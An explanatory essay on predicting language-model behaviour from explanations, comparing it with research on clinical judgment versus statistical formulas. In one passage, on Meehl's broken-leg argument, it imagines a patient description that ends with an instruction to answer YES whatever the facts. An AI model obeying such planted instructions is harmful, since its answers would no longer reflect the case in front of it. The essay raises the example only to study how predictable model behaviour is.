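# How Well People Can Predict AI Behavior from Explanations, and What Research on Clinical Judgment Adds

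## What it means to predict an AI system from its explanation

People who use or oversee an AI system often need to know what it will do with a new case. An explanation of why the system gave an earlier answer, produced by the system itself or by a separate program, may help them. Researchers test such explanations by having someone read one and then predict the system's answer to a new question.

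In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on language models, AI systems that take in and produce text. In one task, the model reads a short description of a patient and answers whether the patient has heart disease. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain of a type that does not suggest a heart problem. His blood sugar, cholesterol, blood pressure and resting heart trace are all normal, and exercise does not cause heart pain. The model answers NO and explains its answer in several paragraphs, which include a list of the five factors that mattered most: the type of pain, the absence of heart pain on exercise, and his normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar.

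Suppose now that the man is between 60 and 70 and nothing else about him changes. Age is missing from the explanation's list of five, which suggests that the model will still answer NO. But the model also wrote that his sex and middle age kept him from being at very low risk, so another twenty years might change its answer. Mayne and colleagues illustrate their method with two patients who differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers.

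The *target model* is the AI system whose output someone tries to predict, in this case the one that reads the patient descriptions. The *predictor* is the person or another AI system that makes the prediction. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors, while Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

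The question about the older man is an instance of *counterfactual simulation*, in which the predictor knows the target model's output on one input and has to predict its output on a changed version of that input. In *forward simulation*, the predictor gets only a new input and has to rely on what they have learned about the model so far. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with undergraduates. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again with explanations attached, and made another round of predictions.

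*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the counterfactual test into symbols. Let $M$ be the target model, $x$ the original input, $y = M(x)$ the model's answer, $e$ an explanation of that answer and $x_{cf}$ the changed input. The predictor $P$ makes two guesses at $M(x_{cf})$:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{cf}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{cf}).$$

Only $e$ differs between the two guesses, so the explanation has helped if the second is right more often than the first. An earlier study of language models, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), applied a stricter rule. Its annotators judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to the changed question. If not, they treated the changed question as impossible to simulate. The older heart patient would probably be excluded under that rule, because the explanation doesn't settle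 his case.

### Kinds of explanation

Predictors may be given different kinds of explanation. A *feature-based explanation* shows which parts of the input moved the output, and by how much. For the heart patient, it might give "non-anginal chest pain" a large weight toward NO and "male" a small weight toward YES. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute such weights. The simplest is to delete or mask a word and measure how far the output shifts. LIME, a widely used program, makes many slight variants of an input, records the target model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. A related program, Anchor, looks for an if-then rule whose conditions, when met, nearly always lead to the same output. Sun points out that separate weights cannot show that two parts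 of the input matter only in combination.

Other explanations use examples. Hase and Bansal built a model that puts each input in the same class as the stored case it most resembles, and showed that case to the user. A doctor might find this natural, since it is like saying that a new patient resembles one from last year.

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own written account of why it answered as it did. Hong and Roth instructed the model to think step by step before answering, which produced an explanation known as a *chain of thought*. They also asked it to justify an answer it had already given, without changing that answer. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. This means that only an explanation written before the answer can influence it.

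None of these explanations is guaranteed to be true of the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the target model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A program trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible text whatever the model did. If the heart model's answer depends on age and its explanation omits age, the explanation is unfaithful on that point, even if its cardiology is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so must be wrong for some inputs.

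They also ruled out asking people to rate faithfulness directly, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Prediction avoids this problem because people's predictions can be checked against the target model's actual output. Mayne and colleagues use prediction as their working test of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

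### Predicting an output, judging it and relying on it

A reader of the heart model's explanation may want to predict the model's next answer, judge whether that answer will be right, or decide whether to act on it. People easily confuse these tasks. Simulation means only predicting what the model will answer. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the answers of a "robot" and not to give their own view of the correct answer.

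A model's answer can often differ from the correct one. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested in January 2026 answered only 48 to 61 percent of the heart-disease questions correctly. A cardiologist who knew every true diagnosis and predicted that the model would give it would be right only that often. By contrast, on tasks where the target model is nearly always right, a predictor can score well just by solving the problem, without knowing anything about the model.

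Whether to rely on an output also depends partly on how well the person would do alone. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that it matters which cases a model gets right as well as how many. If a model fails on cases that people find easy, keeping a person in charge may always have some benefit.

Someone can be good at predicting a system and still be poor at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured how well people predicted a model, how closely they followed it, and how well they corrected its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing formula. In the main experiment, they guessed what the formula would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate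 of the price. The formula used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. Those who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were the best at guessing its output. Yet they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature formula with its weights hidden, although following it would have improved their estimates. The last test item was an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not.

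Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the model more when the highlights look sensible will make better decisions without learning anything about how the model produces its output.

### Where the test came from

The word *simulatability* goes back to Lipton's paper, where it had a more literal meaning than it has now. Lipton used it for the strictest form of transparency, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through, in reasonable time, every calculation that leads to the output. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton argued that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Present-day language models cannot meet the standard because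 they have billions of parameters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field judged explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed testing them in experiments with people. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different, specified output. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the model's output on an input that had already been edited, because this test is easier to run at scale than one that calls for creative answers. Later work on language models has mostly kept Hase and Bansal's version.

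Correctly predicting a calculation's result is weaker evidence that someone knows how the calculation works than being able to work through every step, because they may have reached the result another way.

### Clinical judgment and mechanical prediction

Psychologists studied a related problem long before anyone explained neural networks. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the work of Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* posed the field's central question. Someone has a file of facts and must use them to forecast, for example, whether a prisoner will commit another crime if paroled or whether an applicant will do well in law school. There are two ways to make such a forecast.

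*Clinical judgment* means combining facts "in one's head" (Vrieze, 2016, *Clinstix* lecture notes). The term applies in any field, to admissions officers as much as to psychiatrists. *Mechanical prediction* means combining facts by a fixed rule, so that the same facts always give the same prediction. The rule can be very crude. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job before, and added up the points. Someone who then adjusts the total by feel is using clinical judgment again.

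Meehl's distinction between expert judgment and formulas is about how facts are combined, whatever kind of facts they are. A formula can use a therapist's impression of a patient's mood, for example, if the therapist records it as a number. In many studies comparing the two methods, formulas have usually done at least as well as experts.

Someone predicting an AI system's behavior is in much the same position as Burgess's parole board. In both cases, a judge uses *cues*, the pieces of information available, to predict an outcome that is not yet known, and a score compares the prediction with the outcome.

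| | Predicting a prisoner | Predicting a target model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Psychiatrist or parole board | The predictor |
| Cues | Age, type of offense, work history | The first patient, the model's answer and explanation, the changed patient |
| Outcome | Whether he commits another crime | The model's answer on the changed patient |
| Score | Share of correct predictions | Share of correct predictions |

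Recht states this in general form. For each case $i$, the judge sees data $x_i$ and makes a prediction $p_i$, which a scoring function $S(p_i, y_i)$ grades against the actual outcome $y_i$. The judge's performance is the average of $S$ over all cases. Recht stresses that this set-up requires a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that it measures only average performance. Most simulation experiments fit within those limits, since the target model answers yes or no, or picks one of two options. The clinical findings apply less directly when the output is an essay or a long series of actions, and Mayne and colleagues list free text as an open problem for their own method.

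The target model is also a judge, since it takes cues about a patient and produces an opinion. Psychologists describe human judges with the *lens model*, which treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, $J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i$, and compares the judge's weights with the cues' real relation to the outcome. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the same equation to language models and organizations to see whether they weight the same cues similarly. In the heart-disease experiment, the predictors' instructions call the target model "a doctor". Predictors forecast this doctor's opinion, and their score does not depend on whether the patient is ill.

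In one respect, the target model is far easier to study than a patient or a prisoner, because an experimenter can change the age in a prompt and run the model again within seconds. Nobody can repeat a prisoner's release to see whether he would still reoffend if he were ten years older. Researchers get the right answers for counterfactual simulation by rerunning the model this way, and a predictor with access to the model could often do the same instead of guessing.

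People can't always run the model to find out what it will do. They may have no access to it, the action may be too dangerous to try, or nobody may have thought of the important case in advance. Running the model also may not settle the question, because many language models can give different answers to the same input. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on the same questions to see how much this variation limits prediction. Even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have closed only 78 percent of the gap between unaided accuracy and a perfect score for one model, and 91 percent for the other.

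## How expert judgment compares with simple formulas

When Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts' forecasts with a formula's on the same task. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of them. The oldest, published by Burgess in 1928, covered 3,000 Illinois prisoners on parole. It compared forecasts by three prison psychiatrists with Burgess's simple count of factors. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also made no forecast for a sizable share of the prisoners, while the count gave one for everyone.

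In 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two facts, an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both facts, along with further aptitude tests, interest and personality tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They also interviewed each student. The equation was about as accurate as the counselors for women, and for men it explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

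Wittman's 1941 study found a much larger gap in predicting how well 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings, which Wittman weighted by judgment based on earlier research. Many of the ratings were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the result correctly for 90 percent and the hospital's psychiatrists for 52 percent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Across all patients, they were roughly 81 and 45 percent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' score was too high, because the staff who rated the outcomes were probably influenced by the earlier forecasts.

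Meehl originally counted one of the 20 or so studies as a win for the experts. McNemar pointed out in 1955 that the study's statistics were inflated. Grove and Meehl count it as a tie, which leaves no wins for the experts among those studies.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires the experts and the formula to predict the same cases. Otherwise, if Burgess's psychiatrists had come out ahead, they might have been better judges, or they might have skipped the difficult prisoners. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the research available by the end of the twentieth century. It left out studies in which the experts and the formula judged different people, and comparisons in which only the experts could decline to answer. If an expert's "maybe" clearly meant a middling level of certainty, it kept the study and scored the answer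 as halfway between yes and no.

Ideally, the experts and the formula also work from the same facts. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues found, the experts had everything the formula used and something extra, as Sarbin's counselors did. The formula never had more information than the experts. Grove and colleagues accepted this imbalance because they knew which side it favored. If the experts predict less accurately than the formula despite having extra facts, a lack of information can't explain the result. If they predict more accurately, the extra facts may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that experts are better at combining information.

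Comparisons can also unfairly favor the formula. If a researcher chooses weights for ten test scores so that the weighted total matches the grades of 60 students as closely as possible, some of that match is luck, and the same weights will do worse on next year's students. The researcher therefore needs to *cross-validate* the formula, which means testing it on cases that weren't used to set the weights. Burgess hardly needed this step, because he chose his factors in advance and gave each factor one point.

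### The average advantage

Grove and colleagues found 136 studies that met their conditions, with 617 comparisons between them. The predictions included medical diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and business failures. Some of the judges had no experience and others were medical specialists. The formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single test score to early artificial intelligence programs.

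On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study and counted it as a tie if it was smaller than roughly the gap between 60 and 50 percent correct, or between correlations of .57 and .50. (A correlation of 0 means that predictions have no linear relation to outcomes, and 1 means that they line up perfectly.) The formulas did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties.

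In Grove and Meehl's article, formulas did substantially better than experts in 64 studies and substantially worse in 8. The full report gives ranges because the result depends on how the data are analyzed. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did in 6 to 16 percent. The article's count matches the end of each range that most favors formulas. Even on that count, formulas and experts were about equally accurate in nearly half of the studies.

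Grove and Meehl argue that when experts and formulas predict equally well, the result should count in favor of the formula, since formulas usually cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but it isn't evidence that formulas predict better than experts.

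One aim of the project was to find fields in which experts predict more accurately than formulas. The eight studies in which experts did better had no profession or subject in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. They add that if the two methods were equally accurate, experts should have done better in many more than eight studies.

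The experts did relatively worse when the facts included material from a clinical interview. This is an uncomfortable finding for professions that rely on interviews to learn what a form would miss. A language model's explanation of its answer is similarly vivid extra material, and reading it will not necessarily help people predict what the model will do.

A second large meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, found a similar average advantage for formulas. It covered 67 studies and 92 effect sizes. In the most stringent subset, of 48 effect sizes, formulas were 13 percent more accurate than expert judgment. The advantage was 17 percent for predictions of violent or criminal behavior, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

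### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants, employees and students. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and later results.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
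| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The correlation with job performance was more than 50 percent higher for the formulas' predictions than for the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and the organizations and often had information about the applicants that the formula lacked. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that if an employer hires 30 percent of applicants and has experts combine the scores in their heads, it loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the tests and interviews could have brought.

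Formulas do not predict job performance especially well either. A correlation of .44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Many of the original studies fitted the formulas' weights to the same people whose results they then predicted, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected for chance fit in two ways. One correction suits an employer who keeps refining the weights with new data, and the other suits an employer who applies one group's weights unchanged to the next. Under the stricter correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform the formulas on either.

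The near-tie in the last row of the table is based on little data, since the experts' figure comes from only 161 students in three samples. In one sample, with 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. In another, the correlation was .19 for an admissions committee's ratings and .40 for the formula.

### Evidence since 2020

The research behind formulas' strong reputation for predicting crime had serious weaknesses. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined nine earlier reviews and the 46 studies of unaided judgment they drew on. None of the nine reviews had directly compared unaided judgment with a risk assessment tool, which is a list of risk factors with instructions for rating them. Two-thirds of the 46 studies dated from the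 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Many contained no forecasts. Researchers had instead counted a decision to release someone as a prediction that the person would not reoffend, although officials may release people for other reasons.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr complained in 2014 that most of the evidence for formulas came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that "the average accuracy edge is not drastic". Her description of the edge fits the figures from Grove and colleagues.

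Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, which pooled 31 studies that had directly tested the tools against unaided judgment, with 45,673 judgments in total. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did. The result held across different populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for risk of bias. This largely answers Starr's complaint about other fields.

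In medical prognosis, doctors do about as well as formulas at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models. The usual measure is the chance that a patient who later suffers the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a patient who does not, so .5 is no better than guessing. The median was .73 for the models and .71 for the doctors. The models did better in 31 of 124 comparisons, the doctors did better in 35, and the other 58 showed no significant difference. Four studies also measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, and the models did better on it. Most of this evidence is weak, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

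Doctors have also beaten formulas in intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies of forecasts made within 24 hours of a patient's admission. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a "will die" forecast among patients who died divided by the same odds among survivors. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the standard scoring systems (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

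This result does not prove that doctors are better at combining facts. A doctor at the bedside can see things that a scoring system leaves out, and a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat that patient less aggressively, making the forecast more likely to come true. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the sweeping claim in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) that there are no known cases in which clinicians reliably outperform formulas.

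### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies on Friday night. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The injury will keep the professor home, but broken legs are too rare for past data to give them a weight in the formula.

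Someone predicting an AI system's answers could also face a case like this. If the description of a heart patient ended with an instruction to answer YES whatever the facts, a formula based on age and blood pressure would be little help in predicting the system's answer.

Both sides of the debate accept that such cases exist, but they disagree about how well experts can recognize them. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to prevent a trip to the movies. When an interviewer senses hidden drive in an applicant, that drive is harder to verify and its effect on the applicant's performance is less certain.

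*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* cites a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to decide which patients had a progressive brain disorder. A rule derived from earlier patients was right for 83 percent of new ones, while inexperienced clinicians were right for 63 percent and experienced clinicians for 58 percent. Other clinicians saw the rule's conclusion before giving their own. Among these, the inexperienced were right for 68 percent and the experienced for 75 percent, but both groups would have done better to copy the rule every time. The paper suggests that experts who see a rule's conclusion give their own judgment too much weight.

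The argument therefore supports overruling a formula when the extra fact is easy to check and plainly decisive, but gives much less support to doing so on a general impression. In intensive care, doctors may often have decisive facts that the scoring system lacks.

### Other objections

Many professionals say the debate is needless because they use both expert judgment and formulas. Grove and Meehl reply that the two often disagree about the same person. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant.

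Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics are relevant to decisions about a unique individual, which other critics deny. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers, one with a single loaded chamber out of six and the other with five. Anyone who wanted to live would choose the first, even though the prisoner will play only once.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* raises a more serious doubt, that the experts in these studies may not have been typical or may not have worked as they normally would. The reason for this doubt is that other research has found that people judge well with simple rules of thumb when they face familiar problems in their usual form. The hiring studies partly address it, since the experts in them were assessing people for jobs and organizations they knew.

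Artificial conditions can also make people look better at prediction than they are. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that untrained people recruited online could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. As Viljoen and colleagues explain, these participants were told after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, feedback that practicing clinicians seldom get. When Lin and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 without this feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

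An expert who accepts these findings about the average colleague but claims to be an exception needs a record of past predictions to show it. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, where one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. Long experience can't replace a record of predictions, because in the 136 studies neither experience nor years of professional training made any real difference to how experts fared against formulas.

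Critics also argue that these comparisons use outcomes that suit formulas. Recht points out that such comparisons need a short list of possible outcomes, and a psychiatrist's full account of a patient is harder to score than grades or arrests. But the scoring has sometimes helped the experts, as it probably did in Wittman's hospital. Anyone who believes that experts are better at predicting unscored outcomes needs to propose a way to check.

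Clinicians often say that their job is to change what happens to a patient as well as to predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting its effects. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer a point Starr makes about sentencing. A formula fitted to past offenders estimates how likely someone is to reoffend under existing conditions. A judge needs to know how a longer or shorter sentence would change that likelihood, and a formula that predicts reoffending well can be useless for this. Judges' own guesses about the effects of a sentence are no more trustworthy unless someone has tested them.

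Finally, a formula may go out of date when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of job performance have stayed much the same for decades, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a factor that used to count in someone's favor starts to count against them. They know of no case of this happening. A formula for predicting an AI system would be more likely to go out of date, because the developer can replace the system within months and the new version may respond to the same cue in the opposite way.

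## Why formulas outperform the experts they imitate

Researchers built many of the formulas in these comparisons from records of how earlier cases had turned out. Psychologists have also built formulas using only an expert's past judgments. Such a formula contains no information about outcomes that the expert lacked, yet it usually predicts them slightly better than the expert does. Replacing an expert with this kind of formula is called *judgmental bootstrapping*, and the lens model explains how it can work.

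### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model treats an outcome and a judgment about it as two separate functions of the same cues. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, for example, doctors looked at biopsy slides from patients with a cancer called Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was. The cues were features of the slide, the outcome was how long the patient lived, and the judgment was the doctor's rating.

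A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judgments:

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s.$$

Here $Y_e$ is the outcome, $Y_s$ is the judgment and the $X_j$ are the cues. The weights $\beta$ make each sum fit as closely as possible, and each $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The two weighted sums are $\hat{Y}_e$ and $\hat{Y}_s$, and four correlations describe how these quantities are related.

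| Symbol | Correlation between | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ | $\hat{Y}_e$ and $Y_e$ | How predictable the outcome is from the cues |
| $R_s$ | $\hat{Y}_s$ and $Y_s$ | How consistently the judge applies one set of weights |
| $G$ | $\hat{Y}_e$ and $\hat{Y}_s$ | How well the judge's policy matches the best one |
| $C$ | $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$ | Useful knowledge that the weighted sums miss |

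The judge's achievement, $r_a$, is the correlation between $Y_s$ and $Y_e$. If both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation equals their covariance. Writing each as its weighted sum plus its remainder splits that covariance into four. Two are zero because the fitting method leaves remainders uncorrelated with every cue. The other two are the covariance of the weighted sums and the covariance of the remainders.

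A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The weighted sums have standard deviations of $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the remainders have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The result is the lens model equation:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

A doctor with $R_e = .8$, $R_s = .7$, $G = .95$ and $C = 0$ would have almost ideal weights but an achievement of only .95 × .8 × .7, or .53. A formula fitted to the doctor's ratings applies the same weights every time, which makes $R_s$ equal to 1 and raises the correlation with the outcome to .95 × .8, or .76. The whole gain comes from removing inconsistency, because the formula keeps the doctor's slightly wrong weights. Correcting the weights as well would raise the correlation only to .80.

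### Noise and bias

*Noise* is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) attributed it to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead a clinician to judge identical facts differently on different days. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. For example, a doctor who gives one feature of a slide too much weight will tend to rate patients with that feature too severely.

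Bootstrapping removes noise but copies this sort of bias, since the formula takes its weights from the doctor. Some biases also don't show up in the lens model equation at all. If a doctor rates every patient one point too severely, $r_a$ is the same as it would be without the extra point, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

$R_s$ isn't a pure measure of noise either. A doctor might treat one feature as serious only when another is present, and might follow this rule perfectly. No weighted sum of the separate features would reproduce those ratings exactly, so $R_s$ would be below 1 even though the doctor never wavered. If the rule were a good one, $C$ would be positive and the formula would lose something useful. Goldberg showed that the formula beats the judge only when

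$$G R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

In the example above, the doctor would outperform the formula only if $C$ were greater than .53, which is unlikely for most judges. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes research in which weighted sums fit human judgments well, and rules that depend on combinations of cues usually explain only a little of the variation. People also tend to become less consistent as the number of cues grows.

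### Clinicians against formulas fitted to them

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on a task that seemed to require expert pattern recognition. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Many clinicians believed that the two groups differed in how their scores combined, so a weighted sum should have done poorly.

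Goldberg fitted a formula with 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated .31. The formula did better than its psychologist in 86 percent of the pairs. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 percent of the pairs.

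The gain was small, and the lens model equation shows why. On average, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. Perfect consistency therefore added about .07, but the formulas lost about .05 by leaving out valid knowledge that didn't fit a weighted sum.

The psychologists lost much more accuracy through poor weights than through inconsistency, since the best possible weights for these patients would have given a correlation of .46. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached .44, while the most accurate psychologist reached .39.

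Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. These averages correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove.

Goldberg describes an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that tested the formula on a harder problem. Participants learned to estimate the value of shapes from three visible properties. The true values depended on how the properties combined, so the true rule was not a weighted sum. After training, one participant's estimates had a correlation of .84 with the true values, while a weighted sum fitted to those estimates had a correlation of .89 with the true values.

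### Equal and random weights

One explanation for these results is that experts have good policies but apply them unreliably. Dawes (1979) pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that testing this explanation requires comparing formulas that use experts' weights with formulas that use arbitrary weights. If the experts' weights contain real expertise, the formulas that use them should predict better.

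Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had made this comparison in 1974. For each of several prediction tasks, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the signs, so that each cue counted in the direction common sense suggested. They also put the cues on a common scale and gave them all the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome for four of the tasks. The last column is for weights fitted to known outcomes and tested on new cases.

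| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in two tasks and clearly better in the other two. The judges' policies seem to have contributed little beyond whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Bootstrapping worked in these studies mainly because almost any sensible weighted sum did better than the judges.

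A weighted sum can work well even with inaccurate weights, because different weights tend to put cases in a similar order. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated cues on the same scale, and that one formula computes $X + 2Y$ while another computes $2X + Y$. The formulas give more weight to different cues, yet their results have a correlation of .80. If the cues themselves have a correlation of .5, the results have a correlation of .93. The lens model's $G$ can therefore be high even when the weights are quite wrong, provided that the signs are right.

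Weights fitted to outcomes partly reflect luck, so they predict new cases better than equal weights only when a researcher has enough data to fit them. Dawes estimated that this takes 15 or 20 cases per cue. Equal weights predicted better in the grades tasks, which had 90 students and 10 cues, while fitted weights predicted much better in the psychosis task, which had 861 patients and 11 cues.

Crude weights work only if someone has chosen relevant cues and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and if that direction stays the same whatever the other cues are. Dawes thought that experts were good at choosing cues and knowing their direction, but bad at combining them. In Einhorn's study, the doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict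 survival.

Graduate admissions show why combining cues is difficult. Dawes asks how to compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. The answer depends on how widely each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and most judges don't know either. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with later faculty ratings, although that figure comes from only 23 students. An equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of .48 with the faculty ratings in the full group of 111.

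Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right about 72 percent. Goldberg reanalyzed the data because a few extreme values had distorted several of the ratios. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the formulas beat the loan officers they imitated. The dispute suggests that whether a formula beats the expert can depend on how a researcher prepares the cues. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their formulas.

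### Results across many tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model research. Their working paper covers 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments, and the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. The averages in the working paper were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Judges' achievement, $r_a$ | .55 |
| Match between policies, $G$ | .81 |
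| Predictability of the outcome, $R_e$ | .79 |
| Judges' consistency, $R_s$ | .80 |
| Knowledge outside the weighted sums, $C$ | .05 |
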